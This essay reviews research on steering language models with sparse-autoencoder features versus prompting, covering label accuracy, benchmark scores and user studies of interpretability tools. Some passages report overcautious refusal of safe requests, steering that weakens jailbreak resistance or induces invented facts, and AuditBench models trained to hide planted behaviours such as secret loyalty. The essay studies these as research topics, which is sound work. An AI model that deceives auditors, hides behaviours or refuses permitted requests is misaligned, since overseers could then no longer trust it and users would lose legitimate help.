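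Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. With Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by the output score and 0.328 with selection by the new measure. They report an average gain of 52.52 percent over the output score, though their averages for the three models imply gains of 13 to 41 percent. The measure identifies features with a large effect, but it doesn't identify what that effect is.

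The study's evidence doesn't establish its claim that interpretability stops mattering for the features that steer best. After selection, the coefficient was −0.069, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it relates the quality of an SAE's labels to its percentage gain from selection, not to its final steering score. An SAE that steered well from the start has less room to gain, so the coefficient could be near zero even if its selected features were still the best. The study's first result is more useful to a designer. Good labels are a weak reason to prefer one SAE to another, and the study doesn't measure how far to trust any single label.

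### What 29 features did to Claude 3 Sonnet

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published tests of fewer features in more detail. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. On two knowledge tests, accuracy held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range.

Within this range, Anthropic measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ question set and counted how often the model chose anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how these results changed as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

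| Feature | Measure related to the label | Measure the label does not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender-bias score: up 10% | Age-bias score: up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers: up 50% | Anti-immigration answers: up 21.6% |
| Immigration concerns | Anti-immigration answers: changed by 3.9% | Not reported |

The figures for the political answers appear to be percentage points. The anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. That comparison is a little unfair because the immigration feature responds to the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*), and the questions may have been about other aspects of immigration. Written prompts about abortion also shifted the immigration answers, so part of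 the effect probably comes from associations the model has learned between the two topics.

Turning up a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" raised the model's bias score, though many users would expect a slider with that name to lower it. Anthropic points out that its labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, not the direction in which the feature pushes the model. For example, when asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing being a historically female field. At 12, it ignored the nurse and discussed schoolteachers. The model kept its knowledge at a strength of 5, so a knowledge test would not have caught the unrequested comment.

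Turning up "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives" lowered bias on all nine dimensions, much as one would expect from their labels, though "Neutrality and Impartiality" may slightly reduce accuracy on the BBQ questions. A feature for political neutrality, however, raised anti-immigration answers by 24 percent. That may only have moved the answers closer to an even split, but a user who set the slider to "neutral" might not want this change.

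Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. It sampled ten answers to each question, which made the results noisy. It also steered the model both while the model read the question and while it answered, which may have added to the side effects. But the study tested a production model and reported failures alongside successes, so it is the best evidence that a feature's activating texts don't reliably predict its effects.

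### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. The basic method worked. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Raising it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas to coffee. A feature for regret and mourning made cheerful openings sad.

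Other labels were wrong in ways that would mislead someone adjusting the feature with a slider. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated on the word "exposure" in a passage about photography. Turning it down removed the word from an answer about camera settings. It also removed advice about protective glasses from an answer about chemical experiments, which could be dangerous in a real product.

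Some labels matched the texts that activated the feature but not the effect of steering. A feature labelled as pigeons "and airborne topics" activated on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers raised it and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at all three strengths. Raising a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. With a feature labelled as coffee's effects on health, the model named coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and by 8 its output had started to become ungrammatical.

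Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mentioned coffee. Three of them, in different layers, had the same label but behaved differently. Five were in layer 18, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each of these five labels, the researchers wrote a list of ten fitting words or phrases and checked which feature responded most to it. The feature with the matching label responded most for only two of the five lists, so the labels would be little help to someone choosing between these features for a slider.

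The researchers picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources to be representative, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. They also fixed the random seed and show one continuation for each setting, so soccer may have appeared by chance. The robin is stronger evidence because it appeared at every strength they tried. Ronge and colleagues also raise the good objection that accuracy may have held up in Anthropic's safe range, between −5 and 5, partly because some features hardly affected the model there.

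They conclude that researchers should worry less about what a feature represents and more about what changing it does, much as regulators judge a drug by its effects on patients. That seems right for someone building a slider that adjusts a feature.

### Testing a label before it goes on a slider

Suppose a designer is building a tool for writing laboratory manuals and wants a slider that adds safety warnings. The browser lists a feature labeled "exposure to hazards." The designer can check in five steps whether steering with that feature adds the warnings.

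The first step, before any steering, is to write down a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "At a strength of 5, most drafts will contain more warnings, and the procedure, quantities and length will stay the same." Without a written prediction, it is easy to decide afterwards that any change fits the label.

Next, the designer steers the model on a few dozen varied prompts. Most should be real requests, but some should use the label's words in another sense, as the photography passage did, and some should be unrelated to the topic. For each prompt, the designer samples several responses at each of several strengths, including negative ones. For comparison, the designer also runs each prompt without steering and with steering along an unrelated direction that disturbs the model about as much. If the unrelated direction adds just as many warnings, the label doesn't explain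 the effect.

The third step is to measure the property the label names and several others. For the manual, this means counting warnings and checking length, reading level, tone and whether each quantity is still there. A fixed list will miss unexpected effects, since few people would think to measure age bias when testing a gender feature. Someone should also read pairs of steered and unsteered drafts and write down every difference.

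The fourth step is a blind test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a language model a label and three sets of steered text, one from the labelled feature and two from random features, and ask it which set matches the label. Each set contains 12 short texts, generated from three open-ended prompts at four steering strengths. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so if a designer ran 12 such comparisons on different texts, guessing would give 8 or more correct answers only about 2 percent of the time.

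Random features make this test too easy for near-duplicates. Almost any coffee label would beat a tennis feature, so the other sets should include text from features with similar labels. The judges should also include people who will use the tool, at least for a sample. (A later section covers how users rated slider labels in practice.)

Finally, the designer relabels the feature by its effect. Judges who haven't seen the original label describe what changed, and the designer names the slider from their descriptions. The hazards feature might become "use of the word 'exposure'", which wouldn't make a useful slider, so the designer would move on to another candidate. If the descriptions have little in common, the feature probably doesn't have one nameable effect, and dropping it is better than writing a vaguer label. The designer should record the model, layer and strength range with the new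 label, because the result may not hold for others.

The output score takes one run of the model per feature, so a program can use it to discard the features that do nothing before anyone spends time reading drafts.

### Whether better dictionaries or labels would be enough

Better tools may not remove this mismatch. Anthropic suggests that a larger dictionary might give features with stronger intended effects and fewer side effects, but it had not tested this. A larger dictionary could also split features further, leaving designers with more near-duplicates like the five coffee features. And if early layers mostly detect patterns and later layers mostly produce words, as Arad and colleagues found, even a perfect dictionary for an early layer would consist mainly of features that steer poorly.

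Labels written from the tokens a feature promotes, instead of from the texts that activate it, are more promising. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write such labels for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The judge picked the right set of text about 49 percent of the time with the usual labels, and 56 to 57 percent of the time with labels based on promoted tokens. Combining both kinds of information worked better still, and also improved predictions of which texts would activate the feature.

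These labels take little compute to produce, and they help with features that have no usable page in a feature browser. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as never activating and wrote prompts based on their output labels and promoted tokens. In the residual stream, 62 percent of these features activated on at least one prompt, but only 9 percent did in the feed-forward layers.

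The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features and found that 41 percent of the pairs were similar and 13 percent had no clear relation. In the rest, the two labels described different aspects of the feature, or the output-based label was broader. A feature browser could show both, for example "activates on: business competition; adds: war".

Still, a success rate of 57 percent, when guessing would give 33, is too low for a slider that people will use without checking. The judge saw continuations of up to 25 tokens from open-ended prompts such as "I think", which are much simpler than letters or manuals. Labels made from tokens also can't easily describe features that don't correspond to particular words, such as one that tracks a position in the text. A list of promoted tokens describes a feature's most direct effect, so it would probably not have revealed that an anti-abortion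 feature also changes answers about immigration, which Anthropic found only by asking the model about both topics.

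## Comparing steering with a written prompt

Even a slider with an accurate label may be unnecessary, because the user could type "make this warmer" instead. Researchers usually compare sliders and prompts without users. They have a model write many replies with each method and a stronger language model, called a judge, score them. This makes it practical to test hundreds of concepts, but the results depend on what the researchers tell the judge to look for.

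### How AXBENCH scores a reply

The main comparison is AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues ran on the instruction-trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For two layers in each model, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included each concept, and the unsteered Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies. The examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

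Most of the steering methods used these examples to find a direction. The plain SAE method didn't need them, because the labelled feature already provided a direction. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its replies, and the software put that instruction before the user's request.

Each method then answered ten general instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, picked the best on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. The judge rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

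score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a harmonic mean of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, even for a fluent and helpful reply that omits the concept. The average for SAE features across all four layers was 0.165, which could mean that about one reply in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

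This table averages the two layers of each model:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a small trained add-on that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (a small trained add-on to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and to steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Contrast vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
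| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting beat every steering method, and SAE features were not competitive. Only ReFT-r1, a method introduced in the same paper, came close to prompting, and only on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while none of the steering methods improved much.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept in the labelled examples. The chance that a text with the concept scored higher than one without it rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. This is more evidence that a feature can detect a concept well and still steer poorly.

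### Whether the contest was fair

AXBENCH favours prompting in some ways. The Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions, and the prompt is written directly from the label, so prompting isn't penalised when the label misdescribes the SAE feature. A mislabelled feature gets a low score for its concept even if it steers strongly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very narrow and that the test instructions were not designed to suit them.

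The task is also unlike most writing. Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that AXBENCH requires the concept to appear in the reply even where it makes no sense. For example, if the concept were the Golden Gate Bridge, a recipe would have to mention it, which few people would want.

In another respect, the test favours steering, because the strength for each steering method was chosen from 14 options, while the prompt was a single instruction that nobody revised. Prompting's lead might have been larger if the instruction had been revised a few times, as a person would normally do.

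*Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, tried to improve steering with SAEs by changing the feature labels. It took the labels from users' tags on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched tags such as "baseball" with the features whose activity best predicted them. It ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, discarded features that hardly affected the output, and kept the 50 best matches. The paper also clamped features instead of adding to them, and chose a strength for each one separately. It presents the separate strengths as a departure from AXBENCH, but Wu and colleagues report choosing strengths that way too.

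On several forums, the features scored roughly 0.6, a large improvement on 0.17 and about the same as LoRA's score in AXBENCH. The comparison with LoRA is generous to the features, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the new ones were probably easier, given that prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The paper's full title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". This may be true of contrast vectors, but prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher than the features.

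When *Steering LLMs?* counted only the concept rating, the features nearly matched the prompts, so most of the remaining gap came from the steered replies being less fluent or less relevant. The paper describes feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model that is more useful for research than for products.

Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap further. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering designed to mimic a prompt's effect on activations, and reports beating prompting on AXBENCH at layer 20 of both Gemma models. The gain came from replies that included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) describes a method that outscored every other steering method tested. Prompting was still strongest on AXBENCH, but the new method beat it on tests of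 truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. Both papers were promoting their own methods. The October method also gained 0.14 to 0.19 points on AXBENCH from tuning for each concept, which prompting doesn't require.

### Extraversion and Marie Curie

The results on personality and emotion fit an earlier finding in Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025). They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using contrast vectors made from five prompts that asked for the behaviour and five that didn't, each paired with 20 questions. For comparison, they prompted the same model with "You are" followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

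| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering along one direction can change a model's style but can't supply the facts an answer needs. A model imitating an extravert can answer a question about bread mainly by changing its manner, but imitating Marie Curie might require facts about her life and her work on radium. This is plausible, but they steered only one layer, so better vectors might improve results for public figures. On formatting, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at writing in capital letters.

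Steering nearly matched prompting on personality traits, but it did worse on the other two ratings, relevance and coherence, which the table omits. Across all trials, average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. A steered model may therefore score highly for extraversion while ignoring the question.

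Steering beat prompting by the widest margin at producing faults. It scored more than 60 points higher than prompting at making the model invent facts, possibly because training discourages the model from doing this on request. This could help people who test models for weaknesses, but it is also a risk for people who build sliders, because a control that looks harmless could also make the model invent facts.

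### Auto Steer and the exam questions

With Goodfire's Auto Steer, users don't have to search for features themselves. They type a request such as "be funny", and the program generates examples with and without that quality, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works better than putting the same request in the prompt.

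Two Llama models received 14 requests combined with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with instructions to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour (how well the reply fulfilled the request) and coherence on five-point scales.

| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: correct answers | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
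| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the larger one's by 13.5. The drop varied by request. The smaller model answered 60.8 percent of the questions correctly when steered to be concise, but 24.7 percent when steered to be educational and accessible, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

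Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. The table supports that, but it also shows that the prompts had very little effect. On the larger model, asking for the behaviour raised its score by only 0.02 points. Some requests, such as "be professional", had little room to improve the replies, which were already professional. A prompt that hardly changes the reply will also preserve its accuracy. A fairer test would have strengthened the prompts and weakened the steering until both produced the same amount of humour, and then compared the number of correct answers. The study tried only Auto Steer's default strength, so a gentler setting might have reduced accuracy less.

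### What extra refusals cost

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini refuse more dangerous requests. They identified features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested the candidates, and clamped the one that most reliably increased refusals. They compared this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to consider safety before responding.

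| Setting | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering prevented far more unsafe answers than the system prompt did. But at the higher setting, the model refused two-thirds of the safe requests and got most of the mathematics wrong. It answered the test questions worse rather than refusing them, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the others. However, on another set of safe requests, which contained alarming phrases such as "kill a Python process", the system prompt caused more needless refusals (55.2 percent) than either steering setting.

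Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could lower test scores even more. With it amplified, the model generated the claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the losses seem to come from this kind of steering in general, not from refusal in particular. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same pattern with a Llama model and suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as risky.

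### Three ways for a precise control to fail

The exam scores in these studies measure only one kind of side effect. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, the extent to which steering changes only its target, into three parts. General specificity means that the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unusual or hostile inputs. Testing a warmth slider for business letters would therefore mean checking whether the letter is still well written, whether a refusal in it is still a refusal, and whether both remain true when the draft is angry or sarcastic.

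They applied the framework to needless refusals, such as a model declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with a contrast vector raised the share of these harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 84 to 92 percent. It lowered the model's safety score slightly on plainly harmful requests, from 0.97 to 0.93, but from 0.55 to 0.27 when those requests came with a jailbreak, a passage written to get round a model's safety training. All five methods made all four models easier to jailbreak, even when the training examples included harmful requests that the model should refuse.

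The activations suggest why. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, moving its activations towards those of harmless requests. Steering makes the model more likely to answer any request in that region, including the disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé didn't test prompting the model to make fewer needless refusals, so their study doesn't show whether prompting avoids the problem.

Steering mostly left knowledge and mathematics scores intact in their tests, unlike in the work on Auto Steer and Phi-3 Mini. Steering strength is probably part of the explanation. They chose each strength on separate examples to balance helpfulness against safety, and earlier work also found a range of weak settings that preserve knowledge. A designer can therefore avoid much of the general damage, but damage to related behaviour is harder to avoid because nobody sees it without testing for it.

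Published benchmarks seldom test thoroughly for side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AXBENCH checks for them only through instruction following and fluency. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* gives an example of a problem that average scores can hide. Steering against social stereotypes worked as intended on models that had only their initial training, but on fine-tuned models, which are closer to what products use, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

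### What the judge does not see

Judge scores may also miss benefits of steering. A slider's main attraction is gradual adjustment, but AXBENCH's overall scores count only each method's best strength. Wu and colleagues also plotted the average concept and instruction ratings at each strength, and the instruction rating fell steadily as the strength rose. But an average over 500 concepts doesn't show whether any one slider raises its concept rating evenly. Suppose one warmth slider gives ratings of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 at its four positions, and another gives 0, 0, 0 and 2. They would get the same overall score, though only the first could make a letter slightly warmer. None of these studies tested whether a prompt asking for "slightly" or "much" warmer text gives equally fine control.

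Steering may also last longer than a prompt, because it can act on every token, whereas an instruction at the top of a long conversation may lose influence as the text grows. Tests of single replies can't detect this, but O'Brien and colleagues ran one test over several turns, in which an attacker gradually led the model towards a harmful answer. The attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time against the unchanged model, 43 and 33 percent against the two steering settings, and 29 percent with the system prompt. Steering had no advantage over the prompt here, though resisting an attacker is different from keeping a friendly tone through a long conversation.

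The judge also doesn't know what the user wanted. It rates whether a reply is funny, while the user may care whether the joke suits Taylor's retirement party. A person at a slider can see that a draft has gone too far and pull it back, which a fixed test doesn't allow. (Studies that give people both sliders and prompts can measure this, and a later section covers them.)

Judges also make mistakes when rating replies. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may rate a caricature of a trait above a subtle version, which would favour strong steering. *Steering LLMs?* found that the judge had rated some on-topic replies 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated replies somewhat higher than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

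### Which one to try first

A written prompt is the better choice when the change involves facts, a particular person's identity or a strict format, or when the answer has to stay correct. It is also usually the only choice for commercial models whose activations users can't access. Because prompts are easy to try, any proposed slider should have to outperform a few carefully written ones.

Steering is worth testing when the user wants to adjust manner or mood by degrees, the model is open, and someone will read each draft. It also suits cases where the model won't produce a quality when prompted for it. Combining steering with a prompt may work better than either alone. *Steer Like the LLM* found that adding steering to a prompt consistently made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, though some lost coherence. The designer could put the content in the prompt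 and use weak steering for the tone. The Auto Steer results suggest avoiding full strength, because the smaller Llama model still got 13 percentage points fewer answers right with both methods than with the prompt alone.

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Prompting worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, which suggests that its lead over steering may grow as models get better at following instructions. But Auto Steer did less damage to the larger Llama model than to the smaller one. Two sizes of each model are too few to predict how either method would perform on much larger models.

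## Testing whether internal views help people understand a model

To find out whether a feature page or an activation atlas helps anyone understand a model, researchers have to show it to people and then set them a task that is hard to do without that understanding. Having a judge score the model's replies can show how well a slider controls the model, but it can't show whether people understand the model better.

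### What counts as understanding

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can only change factors such as how much of the model is visible and measure what people can then do.

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by asking them to make predictions about it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes this task for any property that depends on the model, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". A person sees a new input and guesses whether the property will be present, and the researchers compare the guess with what the model does. Researchers can also test whether people catch a model's mistakes or can later use something the model taught them. Success at one of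 these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another.

People may feel that they understand a model without being able to pass any of these tests. The students who tried ConceptViz gave it high ratings, but those ratings don't show that they would pass.

Accuracy means little without a comparison group that does the same task without the internal view. One way to use such a group is to estimate how often the view supplied an answer that people would otherwise have got wrong:

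share of answers supplied = (accuracy with the view − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If people score 80 percent with a view and 60 percent without, the estimated share who learned the answer from it is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or a half. This estimate relies on the simplifying assumption that people who learn nothing from the view do as well as people who never saw it, but it makes experiments with different baselines easier to compare.

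### Guessing which photograph a unit prefers

Feature visualisation makes icons that show what a part of an image network responds to, and Distill's interfaces relied on these icons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from the icons about GoogLeNet, the network in those interfaces. In their study, a unit is a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture, and its activation is the average of the neurons' activations.

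In each trial, reference images showed what activated one unit most and least. The participant then saw two new photographs and picked the one that would activate the unit strongly. The references were either icons or ordinary photographs from the dataset. The researchers had intended the ordinary photographs as a simple baseline.

The 10 participants in the main experiment were right 82 percent of the time with icons and 92 percent with photographs. Without references they were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. By the formula above, participants got about 64 percent of their answers from the icons and 84 percent from the photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and were more often highly confident when they were right.

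A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew image networks. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for an icon and 73 percent for a photograph. Units that earlier work had singled out as easy to interpret were hardly easier than random ones. Participants varied greatly in how interpretable they found the icons.

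So the icons are informative, but a page of photographs is easier to produce and works better. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the two pictures people chose between were also photographs from the same dataset. People could match them by general appearance without knowing what the unit responds to.

### Covering part of the picture

The usual argument for icons is that they isolate the cause of a unit's response. Photographs of dogs contain both eyes and faces, so they can't show which of the two matters. If icons isolate the cause, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the unit's response changes when someone covers part of a picture.

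Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a grey or coloured square over the spot that affected the unit's activation most, and one with the square over the spot that affected it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

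Of five groups of 50 paid online participants, one saw icons as references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, one saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and one saw no references.

People with no references were right 60 percent of the time, probably because covering the main object in a picture usually matters more than covering the sky. People were right about 67 percent of the time with icons and 66 to 67 percent with the other three kinds of reference. Two of the researchers took the same test and did about as well as the paid participants.

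By the formula, the icons accounted for only about one answer in six. The blurred photographs are the most surprising failure, since they directly marked the relevant patch. Perhaps people could see what the unit responded to in the reference pictures but couldn't tell how much of it remained in a partly covered one. The experiment doesn't support the idea that icons show causes better than photographs do.

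### Newer networks and ordinary pictures

Larger networks might be easier to understand, since they have room for more units that each respond to one thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-matching task on nine image networks, using 84 randomly chosen units from each. They collected more than 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

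With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every network, and they did better with photographs than with icons on all nine. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters.

More importantly, accuracy fell steeply with photographs, and close to the level of guessing with icons, when the researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. In the standard version, the picture to identify is one of the strongest activators in the whole dataset. In the first harder version, it was at the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99 percent of the dataset did. Accuracy fell again at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had found easy in the standard version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

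The strongest examples on a feature's browser page prepare people only for extreme values, which is a problem for any panel that shows how active a feature is. A gauge for "formal tone", for example, will mostly show ordinary values. Feature pages should therefore include examples from the middle of the range, as the better labelling methods do.

### Knowing the rule and missing the mistake

People can learn to predict a model's output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this with a model that estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. In four experiments with 3,800 people, they varied whether the model used two facts about an apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

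Suppose the formula were as follows, with invented numbers:

price = $300,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $200,000

Anyone can use this rule to predict the model's estimate, which is $800,000 for a 700-square-foot apartment with one bathroom and $1.4 million for the same apartment with three. Few buyers would pay $600,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small apartment, but the rule doesn't include that fact. Participants have to know it themselves and remember to use it.

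In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overestimated their prices.

People who saw the formula with only two facts were best at guessing the model's predictions. They followed those predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't.

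Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted participants from the apartment, and their later experiments support this. When participants estimated the price before seeing the model, those with a visible formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The group that saw all eight numbers in the formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

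The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, and an estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms anyway. Still, the model was far simpler than anything in a feature browser. If eight numbers were too many, a display of the 32 features that some autoencoders keep active on every token could easily be worse. GLTR's coloured words, which helped people detect machine-written text, may have worked because they show less and mark where to look, as the note about unusual apartments did. (A later section covers TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard whose users noticed bias in the replies.)

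### Searching for a planted behaviour

An auditor has a harder job than the apartment buyers, because nobody tells the auditor which inputs bring out the fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of models to measure how much different tools help auditors. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained not to confess it. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

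The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made it practical to repeat each search 16 times. Every version of the agent could chat with the model under investigation, and most also had one extra tool. The agent ended each search with ten guesses, and the search counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
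|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with the same help | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. In user-turn sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. Text completion drops the chat format. None of these methods requires access to activations.

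Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. The rate stayed at about 34 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, with the same training against confession. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

The autoencoder tool listed the features that were most active on 50 general prompts. A loyalty that appears only when someone asks about a particular country might not have been active on any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail even when a tool produced good evidence. It sometimes called the tool too rarely, couldn't separate the useful output from noise, or didn't turn what it saw into a guess.

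The benchmark measures how useful the tools are to one AI agent, not to human auditors, who might do better or worse on each of these counts. The results still suggest that someone with a limited budget should try many varied prompts before building a feature display.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

One ambitious test is whether a model's internals can teach people something they didn't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games.

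AlphaZero compares many continuations before it moves. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for a direction in activation space along which the preferred one scored at least as high as the others at every step. The resulting direction resembles a contrast vector, but the examples come from the program's choices, so nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

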